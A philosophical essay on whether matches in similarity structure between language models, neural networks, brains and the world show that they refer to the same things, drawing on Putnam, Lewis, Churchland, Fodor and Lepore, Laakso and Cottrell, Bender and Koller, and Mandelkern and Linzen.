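According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam treated radical indeterminacy, such as "cat" possibly referring to cherries, as an absurd result that counts against metaphysical realism. This is roughly the view that the world makes our theories true or false independently of how we could check them. In *Models and Reality* he instead explained our understanding of language through verification and proof. Realists have to find something else that connects words with things.

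### Causes, and the reply that they are "just more theory"

Causation is the obvious candidate for fixing reference. On a causal theory, "Ada" refers to the diamond because the jeweller was holding it when she chose the name. Putnam replied that the causal theory is just more theory, another set of sentences that need an interpretation. Suppose we add the word "caused" to the language, along with the true sentence "Ada caused the jeweller to write this label." We can permute "caused" as well, so that it relates the zirconia to the jeweller's writing. The sentence stays true, and "Ada" still refers to the zirconia. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality had seemed to anchor language in reality but now became one more relation.

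Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. The causal theorist requires that words refer to the things that really caused their use in the right way, not that an interpretation make sentences about causation come true. The diamond was in the jeweller's hand and the zirconia was not, whatever anyone takes the word "caused" to mean.

Lewis also explained why Putnam's answer can seem unbeatable. Whenever a defender names a constraint on reference, a challenger can ask what fixes the reference of the words used to state it. The defender can only repeat the answer or give another that raises the same question. The challenger can therefore keep asking, even if the defender has correctly described what fixes reference.

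Lewis is right about this. Putnam's answer works against anyone who hopes to secure reference by adding more sentences, but an actual causal link is not a sentence. For example, training a language model on more text about what causes what gives it more theory, while connecting it to a camera changes its causal relation to the things in front of the lens. However, Lewis's reply shows only that something outside the sentences could fix reference, not that causation does, and Lewis himself thought that causal theories fail in some cases.

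He also described when structure can help. Suppose a detective announces that one person, "Jack the Ripper", committed a certain series of murders. The new name gets a referent because the other words in the announcement already have theirs. The method also works for two new names at once, if the detective names an accomplice, Jill, and describes how she and Jack were related. It fails when we try to introduce the whole vocabulary together, because no words with established referents are left to define the new ones. A similarity matrix with no labels has the same problem. Once some of its items have referents for other reasons, the distances can help to identify the rest.

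### Beyond the sample

Even if something ties our words to every stone we have examined, it is still open whether "diamond" applies to the next one. If a jeweller has sorted six stones out of ten into diamonds and others, there are 2⁴, or 16, ways to extend her sorting to the remaining four. All 16 agree with her on the six she has examined, but each gives "diamond" a different extension.

Goodman's puzzle about "grue" and "green" shows why the wrong extensions are hard to dismiss. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Goodman's companion word, "bleen", swaps the two colours. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". They would have to define it as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

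Similarity ratings would not distinguish such a person from someone who judged colours by green and blue, however many stones they both rated before 2050. The permutation argument reinterprets words for things already in front of us. A reliable link to those things would defeat that argument but not the one from grue, because the link does not cover cases nobody has encountered yet.

Lewis proposed a constraint that covers both problems. Most of the countless collections of things are arbitrary, he argued, and our words are eligible to refer only to the minority whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. He took the idea from the philosopher G. H. Merrill but made eligibility a matter of degree. He ranked silver things as a more natural class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. An object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and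 his left shoe ranks low, but it can still be referred to, as he pointed out he had just done. The best interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of what we say.

In the example of the jeweller's stones, the proposal fixes what the names refer to by first fixing what the predicate "is harder than" stands for. The zirconia is as natural an object as the diamond, so naturalness gives no reason to prefer one as the referent of "Ada". But hardness is a natural relation, and the permuted relation, which puts the zirconia above the diamond, is not. Once "is harder than" stands for hardness, the order of the stones determines which stone each name refers to. Newman had thought it absurd that some relations should be important in the world itself, but Lewis held that it is a fact about nature that some properties and relations are more natural than others.

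If Lewis was right, a match in structure is better evidence that a model and a person refer to the same things, because any system's concepts would tend to refer to the same natural classes. The evidence would be strongest for words like "diamond", where one natural class clearly stands out, and weaker for "jade", which covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A system that favoured natural classes more strongly than we do might use its concept for only one of them. Many of the things people care about, such as a fair price or a good meal, are further from any natural class than jade is.

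Newman's last point is also a difficulty for Lewis. Animals differ in weight, lifespan, diet, ancestry and range, and all of these may be fairly natural. Someone who could choose from enough natural relations, and combine them, could find a fair match for a great many similarity structures. Requiring naturalness rules out "remove" and "grue", but it may still leave several candidate relations.

### Two minds, or a mind and the world

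Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, argue that Newman's objection doesn't apply to experiments on AI models. They compared the word vectors of 14 language models with brain scans of people who read or listened to stories. After fitting a mapping on about 950 examples, they used it to guess from a scan which word the person had read or heard. One data set had 1,291 possible words. In the better results, the right word was among the ten closest candidates about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance.

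They point out that Newman's objection applies only if a researcher claims that *some* relation has the right structure. Li and colleagues compared two specific relations: which word is nearest to which in the model, and which is nearest to which in the brain data. They describe these as the same relation and say that Newman himself proposed this remedy.

The reply succeeds for a comparison between two minds, because the researchers choose a distance measure, apply it to both systems, and have to accept whatever agreement they get. A relation defined to guarantee a match, like "remove", would have matched perfectly, but the actual success rate was far from perfect. A high correlation in representational similarity analysis (RSA) is likewise a real discovery, because it could have turned out low.

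But Newman needed a known relation between events in the world, and the relations in this experiment hold among brain recordings and among vectors. The results would be the same if the words referred to nothing. One text in the experiment was from *Harry Potter*, and "Potter" was among the words the mapping identified correctly. Ramidi and Scharp therefore separate the hypothesis that different systems share a structure from the hypothesis that this structure represents the world accurately, and evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second.

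To compare a mind with the world, we first need to know which relation among things in the world should correspond to closeness in the mind. If we may pick any relation we like, Newman's objection applies in full, and finding a match is trivial. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a relation in advance. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes how Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the locations of places from a language model's internal activity. The experiment could have failed, so its success is informative. But the researchers chose geography, and their choice cannot make the model's activity about places, since the model would be the same if nobody had looked.

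Another proposal is that the training process selects the relation. As Ramidi and Scharp explain it, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola suggest that the relevant relation is how much more often two events *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance, measured by log[P(*a*,*b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))]. Certain kinds of training push the products of a network's vectors towards these values. If every observation corresponds to exactly one event and every event to one observation, then pictures, sounds and text all yield the same table of values, and a network trained on any of them would learn the table for the events themselves. This answers Newman's objection better than a relation chosen by a researcher, because the relation helps produce the vectors. The weak point is the assumption about observations. Ramidi and Scharp object that plenty of writing and many images do not record observations.

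Text also has a structure of its own. Sentences about Paris resemble sentences about Lyon more than they resemble sentences about Tokyo, so a model that had learned only the patterns of words could have vectors arranged like the cities on a map. Williams raises this possibility as a rival explanation, in which the vectors correspond to the world only because they correspond to language, and the correspondence to language is what explains the model's behaviour. The vectors would then match the cities and the words about the cities equally well, so we could not tell from the match which of the two they represent.

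## Theories that identify meaning with a place in a similarity space

The distances among a language model's vectors for cities don't settle whether those vectors are about the cities or about the words for them. This isn't a problem if a concept's meaning consists only of its relations to other concepts, as some linguists and philosophers have held. In the 1990s, a dispute over one version of this view led two researchers to compare the similarity structures of neural networks and ask whether the networks represented the same things.

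### Contrasts and inferences

Structuralism about meaning is the view that a word gets its meaning from how it contrasts with other words. The best-known example is from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for its meat, while French uses "mouton" for both. Saussure concluded that "sheep" and "mouton" differ in what he called value, because "sheep" contrasts with "mutton" and "mouton" has no such counterpart (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024, *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*).

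The contrast also affects the extension here, since "mouton" covers the meat and "sheep" does not. But we can see this only because we already know that "mouton", "sheep" and "mutton" all have to do with sheep. We couldn't learn that from the pattern of one word against two, because English "know" and the French pair "savoir" and "connaître" show the same pattern and have nothing to do with sheep.

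Conceptual-role theories use inferences instead of contrasts. On these theories, "squirrel" means what it does partly because people infer "animal" from it. "Animal" is connected in the same way to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a chain of inferences links "squirrel" to "Australia". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out the usual argument from here to semantic holism, on which a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others:

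1. Some of the inferences that people draw with a word are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are part of its meaning, all of them are.
3. So all the inferences that people draw with a word are part of its meaning.

The usual support for step 2 comes from Quine. He argued that no principled line separates sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "squirrels are animals", from sentences that report facts about squirrels. He also held that experience never tests a sentence by itself. When a prediction fails, it counts against a whole body of theory, and we choose which part to give up. Donald Davidson belongs to a related tradition, which holds that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings all together rather than one at a time.

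Atomists reject step 1 and usually tie each word to the world separately, through causal links. Molecularists accept step 1 but reject step 2, saying that only a few inferences help fix a word's meaning. They then have to separate those inferences from the rest, which requires the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine attacked.

### If every relation counts

If all the inferences you draw with a word contribute to its meaning, then learning that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants changes what you mean by "elephant". Changing your mind also becomes hard to describe. Someone who used to say "Dogs are good pets" and now says "Dogs are not good pets" has changed the meaning of "dog", so the new sentence doesn't deny the old one. Two people can't disagree about dogs either, because if they seem to, they mean different things by the word. Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings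 and the Stability of Content*, call this instability perhaps the chief difficulty for holism, since different people will probably never mean the same thing. An AI model wouldn't share a concept with anyone either, because no measured match in structure is perfect.

In *Holism*, Block (1998) lists three replies. Holists can accept that changing a belief and changing a meaning are the same thing. They can divide meaning into two factors, one of which is stable. Or they can say that meanings are more or less similar, rather than simply the same or different. On this last view, you and I mean nearly the same thing by "elephant", and that is enough for us to talk about elephants.

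This last reply needs a measure of similarity, and the obvious one, shared beliefs, is circular. Suppose two people mean similar things by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. They share those beliefs only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which a holist denies. The reply also fails for some words. A person who grew up in Omaha has beliefs about it that barely resemble those of someone who has only heard the name. Yet the first person can answer when the second asks whether it is cold in Omaha, because they are talking about the same city, so something other than similar beliefs must make the name refer to the same city for both.

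### Churchland's maps

The philosopher Paul Churchland seemed to have a measure that avoids the circularity. In his state-space semantics, a concept's content is its position relative to other concepts in a network's space of activity. Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley trace his interest in such spaces to a model of the cerebellum he came across in about 1983 (*Churchland on Connectionism*, 2012). He published his first major paper on the subject in 1986.

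A network that learns to tell male faces from female ones illustrates the theory. Each face produces a pattern of activity in the network, and that pattern is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. After training, typical male faces lie close together in one region and typical female faces in another. Ambiguous faces fall near the border and exaggerated ones at the far ends. The philosopher Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, describes the mature theory in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). On his account, the theory holds that concepts are dense regions of such a space and that thinking consists of turning one pattern of activity into another.

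Brown adds that we can expect the map to be accurate to the extent that the training faces are a representative sample and the difference between male and female is real in that population. Both conditions concern the faces, so nobody could check them by measuring distances inside the network.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked Churchland's theory in a 1992 book on holism. The theory counted two concepts as similar if they had similar positions in the *same* space, and Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. Presumably the two spaces must at least have the same dimensions. If one of my dimensions for faces is the width of the nose, one of yours must be too. But whether your dimension stands for the same property as mine is a question about sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

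In their later example, you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska therefore has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. They argued that Churchland's theory gave no way to say how many such differences our concepts can have and still be similar.

### Twenty networks and 627 colour samples

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match. On their proposal, points in two networks represent the same thing exactly when they stand in the same distance relations to the other points. To test whether different networks could be alike in this sense, they trained small networks to sort 627 readings of the light from colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense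 organs of different species:

| Encoding | Input to the network |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 light readings, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | the same 12 readings as 96 ones and zeros |
| Gaussian | the same 12 readings, each spread over five units as a bump |
| Sequential | the three digits of the sample's number in the list |

For each encoding, they trained five networks from different random starting values. Every network had three hidden units, the artificial neurons between input and output. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. They then recorded the hidden units' activity for each sample and measured the straight-line distance between the activity patterns for every pair of samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network. They used these distances to compare the networks, a method neuroscientists later called representational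 similarity analysis (RSA).

Networks with the same encoding all correlated above 0.87. Networks with different encodings had average correlations above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian groups, and somewhat lower when one network had the sequential encoding. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used only the real and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same encoding but different numbers of units had an average correlation of 0.93.

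So a difference in the number of neurons does not prevent a match, which answers that part of the challenge. The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs were already correlated at nearly 1 before training, contrary to what Laakso and Cottrell had expected, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The networks did more than copy their inputs, since in the second experiment the distances among hidden states correlated with those among the real inputs at only 0.23. But the sequential encoding, the only one almost unrelated to the others, also gave the poorest match. In the second experiment, networks with real and sequential inputs correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mostly to shorter training.

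All the networks had also learned to give the same five answers. Such networks tend to place samples with the same answer close together, so some of the agreement comes from the categories the experimenters taught.

The sequential networks give another reason to doubt what a match shows. They received no information about light. The list began with 115 reds, followed by 120 yellows and then the other colours, so a network could learn to answer "red" whenever the sample's number was low. Its hidden states may have been about red samples or about low numbers, and we could not have determined which from a higher correlation with the other networks.

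As in other uses of RSA, Laakso and Cottrell matched the points in two networks by their labels, here the input samples that produced them. The correspondence between individual points therefore came from the inputs rather than from the distances. If having the same distance relations were enough for two points to represent the same thing, the four villages in the earlier example would represent the four colours.

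Churchland welcomed the results in a 1998 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity*. Its central claim, quoted by Shea (2003) in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, is that a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable, objective features of the environment. The point's position relative to the axes no longer matters. The causal requirement rules out the villages, but it also means that Churchland's theory does not rest on similarity alone.

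### Similar meanings with different extensions

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue first that similarity of meaning would be of little use even if we could measure it. A theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Expressions with the same meaning apply to the same things, but expressions with similar meanings may not. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a man in that condition is still alive. It doesn't help to say that "Nixon is dead" is roughly true if Nixon is in a state similar to being dead, because dogs are similar to cats and it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

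A defender of similarity can reply that each person's word has its own exact extension, and that similar meanings have extensions that overlap almost completely. Fodor and Lepore have a good answer to this. Male college seniors are much more like female college seniors than like rocks, but no one belongs to both groups of seniors. So two concepts can cover similar things without overlapping at all. Two people with similar concepts may well agree about nearly every case, but something other than the similarity has to explain why.

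They make a related point about combining words into sentences. Cats are similar to leopards, and leopards are similar to explosions in being dangerous, but cats aren't similar to explosions. So if the words in two sentences are only similar in meaning, the sentences as wholes may not be similar. Their example changes the respect in which things are compared. With a single straight-line distance, if "cat" is 0.2 from "leopard" and "leopard" is 0.3 from "explosion", then "cat" can be at most 0.5 from "explosion". Small differences can still add up over a long sentence, so a fixed measure weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

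Fodor and Lepore argue that explaining action requires the thing someone wants and the thing her belief is about to be the same, not just similar. We explain what people do by a rule: if someone wants something and believes she won't get it unless she takes a certain step, then other things being equal she will try to take that step. This explains why a woman who wants a diamond, and believes she won't get one unless she goes to the jeweller, goes to the jeweller. Suppose she also believes she won't get a cubic zirconia, which is made to resemble a diamond, unless she goes to a market stall. If similarity were enough for the rule to apply, we would have to predict that she will try to go to the stall too, even though she doesn't want a cubic zirconia. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a tiger in it can look very like one without, and that telling such cases apart is a good part of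 what minds are for.

This shows only that the rule needs identity of content within one person, not between people. In the woman's own space, diamonds and imitations can have different positions, and the rule can require that her desire and her belief involve the same position. A psychologist could apply the rule this way to millions of people without assuming that any two of them have the same concept. The argument is stronger when one person acts for another. If a shop assistant's concept of a diamond is only similar to the customer's and also covers zirconia, he may sell her the wrong stone and believe that he has given her what she asked for.

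### Neurons are not meanings

The second half of Fodor and Lepore's paper argues that Churchland has no measure of similar meaning in any case, because he confuses two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each axis stands for a property, and a position on it shows how far a concept involves that property. For example, if an axis in a space of faces stood for the owner's weight instead of the width of the nose, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. In a neural space, each axis stands for a neuron, and a position on it shows how active that neuron is. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, so according to Fodor and Lepore they explained at most how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. That is like explaining how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, and has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

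Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to be fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, and they object that this does not preserve concepts. Suppose my space has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, and you place rocks exactly where I do on all three. But your space also has a dimension for how alive things are, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts of a rock are hardly similar, even though my space fits inside yours.

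The example works against a test that compares only the shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell's test compares distances, which depend on every dimension. Suppose rocks and bricks are 0.2 apart on the three shared dimensions, and you place them 0.9 apart on the fourth. The distance between them in your space is the square root of 0.2² + 0.9², or about 0.92. The difference would lower the correlation between your distances and mine, provided the tested items included bricks or other lifeless things.

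Shea replies more generally that Fodor and Lepore assume each neuron contributes its own piece of meaning, so that an extra neuron must add an extra dimension of meaning. Churchland had given up that assumption by 1998. A network with three hidden units can sort the same samples into the same clusters as one with ten, and Shea attributes content to the clusters rather than to individual units.

Grindrod and colleagues defend graded meaning for models of language in a similar way. They illustrate such a model with invented counts of how often words occur near each other:

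| | near "paws" | near "bark" | near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

These rows give a cosine of 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The columns count words and don't stand for properties such as furriness, so nobody had to decide which properties are basic. In larger models the axes usually have no interpretation. If a larger collection of text doubled every count, all three vectors would move, but the cosines between them would stay the same. Grindrod and colleagues call such movement absolute instability. They call changes in the relative distances differential instability, and they argue that only these changes could threaten communication.

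They built two models and tested how much the relative distances changed when they added text to each. The simpler model began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and counted the words within ten places of each target word. The nearest neighbours of "know" included "understand", "see" and "think". In both models, a word's resistance to change was roughly proportional to how often and how consistently the texts used it. News about the Seattle Zoo would therefore change the meaning of "elephant" very little. This is a good answer to the original worry about instability for anyone who accepts that communication requires only similar meanings.

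A word's place in a similarity space does not by itself determine its extension, the set of things it applies to. To compare the neighbours of "know" in two models, we have to know that "understand" is the same word in both, which we can tell from the spelling. We can then learn a good deal from relative distances. Grindrod and colleagues describe a study by Hamilton and colleagues that compared texts from different periods and found that "awful" had moved from near "impressive" to near "terrible". This is evidence that people came to apply the word to different things, but only because most of the words around it had kept their meanings.

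Fodor and Lepore are mistaken in thinking that two spaces need the same dimensions before we can compare them. But they are right that a match between neural distances is not in itself a match in content, and that Churchland needed an argument for inferring the second from the first.

### If causes fix some meanings, why not all?

Even when the axes stand for properties, something must determine which ones. Fodor and Lepore ask why we should locate apples in a space of colours instead of red in a space of fruits. One answer is that only sensory properties can be axes. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Churchland tacitly believed this, and they reject it as an implausible form of empiricism. *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012) argues that empiricism about concepts is more workable than either side supposed, though it creates further problems for Churchland's theory. Sensory axes would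 suit apples better than fair prices, which have no characteristic look or sound.

The axes can't get their content from the concepts located on them. If "apple" gets part of its meaning from its place on the redness axis, that axis can't get its meaning from its relation to "apple" without circularity. Churchland answered that causal relations to the world fix what the axes mean. Fodor and Lepore then ask why causal relations couldn't fix the meaning of the other concepts too. If red things give the concept of red its content by causing it, dogs should be able to do the same for the concept of a dog, and its position in the space wouldn't be needed to determine its meaning.

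Churchland's 1998 account gives every point both a position and a set of causal relations, which makes it a version of the two-factor reply on Block's list. In the usual form of that reply, one factor is a concept's role in thought and the other is its reference. Two people with very different beliefs about elephants can then still disagree about them, because their words refer to the same animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that shared reference also removes the circularity in measuring similarity. Two people's concepts of a cat are alike if most of their beliefs about cats are true under the same conditions. But this makes reference an input to the measurement, so a high score can't establish that the two people refer to the same things.

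Two-factor theories also have to explain how the two factors are connected. Fodor and Lepore asked in their 1992 book why something couldn't have the same role in thought as "water" and yet refer to the number four. If position and reference are independent, nothing prevents this, and even a perfect match in position would be no evidence of shared reference.

In Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, 115 red samples produced 115 patterns of hidden activity, most of them slightly different. On Shea's theory of content for neural networks, we use the distances between these patterns to decide whether they are many instances of one representation or many different representations. If they form a cluster well apart from the others, they are instances of one. The cluster represents a property that its samples share and that matters to the task the network learned, so the distances alone don't determine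 what it represents. In these experiments, Laakso and Cottrell chose the task and what each output stood for.

Position therefore picks out the representations but does not give them their referents. This also changes how we should interpret Laakso and Cottrell's test. Shea regards a positive result as a very strong sufficient condition for sameness of content, but not a necessary one, because two networks can have clusters with the same content arranged in different ways. He cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task reached quite different arrangements. The condition is sufficient only for networks that receive the same samples and learn to give the same answers. Without that restriction, the colours and the villages would pass the test. Even with it, a correlation below 1 can hide a mix-up between neighbouring items.

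Unlike these networks, people don't share a training history. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that the simulations therefore can't answer Fodor and Lepore's question about the different background information people bring to a concept, as in the Nebraska example. Treating content as a matter of degree accounts for some of that variety, but the Omaha example shows that people can still refer to the same thing when their concepts are not similar.

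Relations between concepts may do more for reference than Fodor and Lepore allow. Causal links could plausibly tie "dog" to dogs, but it is less clear what they would tie "unless" or "quickly" to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Even for "dog", relations might help to fix the referent without every small difference in them changing it. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (Jackman 1999) argues that a holist need not accept instability. The meanings of all our words may depend on all our beliefs together, but many different sets of beliefs may yield the same meanings, just as many different sets of votes elect the same candidate. Lewis's preference for natural classes could have this effect, since small differences in what people believe about diamonds would rarely make a different natural class the best fit.

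## Theories that add causes or use to structure

Relations among concepts may help fix what each concept refers to, but something must also connect at least some of the concepts to the world. Philosophers have proposed two main connections, the history that links a word or internal state to a thing and the way a system uses its internal structure. Both are harder to find in a language model than in a person because language models learn mostly from text.

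### Symbols explained by more symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. The answers look fluent to people outside, but Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols come to be about things in the world, and not only connected to other symbols. He compared a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word they look up leads only to more words they don't know.

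Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that they face the same difficulty. The characters in the dictionary are arbitrary shapes, whereas a model gives nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Even so, each vector gets its place from text alone. They also found that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different connections:

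| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation takes the word to mean |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a database |

Of the five kinds of grounding, only referential grounding connects a representation to actual dogs. The other four connect one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the second one about dogs. "The Vector Grounding Problem" raises the same objection to Harnad's own solution, which was to tie symbols to sensory images and feature detectors.

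A similarity structure provides relational grounding, which comes from how concepts relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one is right for our world.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models with a story. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

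The octopus handles small talk well. When one islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus gives a stock reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has no way to connect words to sticks or bears.

This is partly a prediction about behaviour, and newer language models often do better than predicted. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière reported that models often gave plausible answers to such questions. In their version of the story, the islanders may never notice the switch. But the doubt about meaning remains, because the octopus has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

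Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued instead, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), that models learn the part of meaning that consists of relations among expressions, even if they don't learn reference. They also pointed out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent, according to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025). This is convincing for words like "and" and "therefore". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure alone may give such words all their meaning, so for these words a match in structure could be a match in meaning.

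But we may still need reference for "diamond" and for people's names. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give a practical reason to keep it. Suppose a model writes a biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano that puts him at the wrong university. If "Peano" in that text refers to nobody, the text isn't wrong about him.

### Twin Earth

Whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts depends on whether reference requires the ability to recognise them. Externalists about reference say it doesn't. They hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain this view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with an example from Hilary Putnam.

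Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid people drink there is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings about the liquid they each call "water", but the woman on Earth refers to H₂O and her double refers to XYZ. If the woman visited Twin Earth, pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "That's water", she would be wrong, although neither she nor anyone else could tell. Mandelkern and Linzen add that when chemists later discovered water's composition, they found out what people had been talking about all along, and the meaning of "water" didn't change.

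If both women rate the similarity of water, milk, wine and oil, their ratings are identical, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a correlation of 1. If the four liquids are unevenly spaced, only one matching preserves every distance, and it pairs "water" with "water". But the two women use "water" to refer to different liquids. Putnam's permutation argument was that structure does not determine what words refer to, and this example suggests that a speaker's surroundings can determine this.

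Baggio and Murphy point out that some philosophers reject Putnam's verdict. One could hold that before chemistry, "water" referred to any liquid that looked and behaved like water, including XYZ. The women would then refer to the same things. This view is harder to accept for words whose users care about more than appearances. People bought diamonds long before anyone knew what they were made of, and a buyer who received a perfect imitation would still have had reason to complain.

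Putnam's other example comes from ordinary life. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and believe exactly the same things about both. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when that person says it. Part of the explanation is deference, since ordinary speakers use the word for whatever the experts use it for. In such a person's similarity structure, elm and beech are the same distance from every other tree, so swapping them leaves the structure unchanged. The structure therefore doesn't determine which concept is which, even though the two words refer to different trees.

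### Reference through other people's words

Mandelkern and Linzen use this idea to defend the view that a language model's words may refer. They first imagine ants that happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who texts the same sentence. Luke's message is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but the ants' trail isn't false, because it isn't about anyone.

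In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke has never met Peano and knows of him only from one mistaken sentence he read. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Yet his message makes a false claim about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel. They conclude that the name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

A language model trained on the same sentence could produce the same message. Unlike the ants' trail, its input was a string of letters that people had used to talk about Peano. If the model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the model has never had contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that the model belongs, only that the usual reasons for excluding it are weak. For example, some philosophers say that a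 speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. But Luke intended to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he referred to Peano anyway.

Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for names and perhaps for words like "water", but deny that it covers most of language. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. The histories of "democracy" and "love" don't lead back to an object that someone once named. Models also split text into pieces that may not be words with their own history. One OpenAI tokeniser, the program that splits the text, cuts "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

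They also make a more basic objection, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that people rather than words refer to things. Luke's message is about Peano because Luke meant to communicate something and his reader interpreted it. In their view, a language model can play a character who seems to have intentions, but it can't form any itself.

They ask us to imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. It might write as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they think it obvious that nothing about reference would follow from that fluency. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the imagined model has the same forms as an ordinary one but the wrong history, so on their theory its words shouldn't refer. The example therefore supports their theory at least as much as it supports their critics.

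The dispute about intentions is harder to settle, but it matters less here than the fact that the theory gives similarity structure no role. Søgaard objects that a model could satisfy the theory even if it had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. He describes two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has learned the link between slamming and doors, and the other a spurious link between Benny and doors. Their words have the same history, so we can't conclude from a theory based on history alone that the first model understands the sentence better.

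Mandelkern and Linzen set out to explain what words refer to, not what a model understands. Their conclusion concerns the words a model produces, whereas researchers who compare similarity structures measure internal states. This limits what their conclusion covers but doesn't refute it. An internal state can guide a system badly even when the corresponding word refers to the right thing. For example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, but might cut down a beech when asked to cut down an elm.

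### Structures that a system uses

Theories of representation based on use apply directly to internal states. In Nicholas Shea's version (*Representation in Cognitive Science*, 2018), a structural correspondence can give a system's states their content if the system exploits it. An exploited correspondence is one that the system's processing depends on and that explains its success at a task.

Williams illustrates this with the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of links among the cells corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain finds a short route to a goal by running through these links while the rat stands still. If the links matched the layout less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

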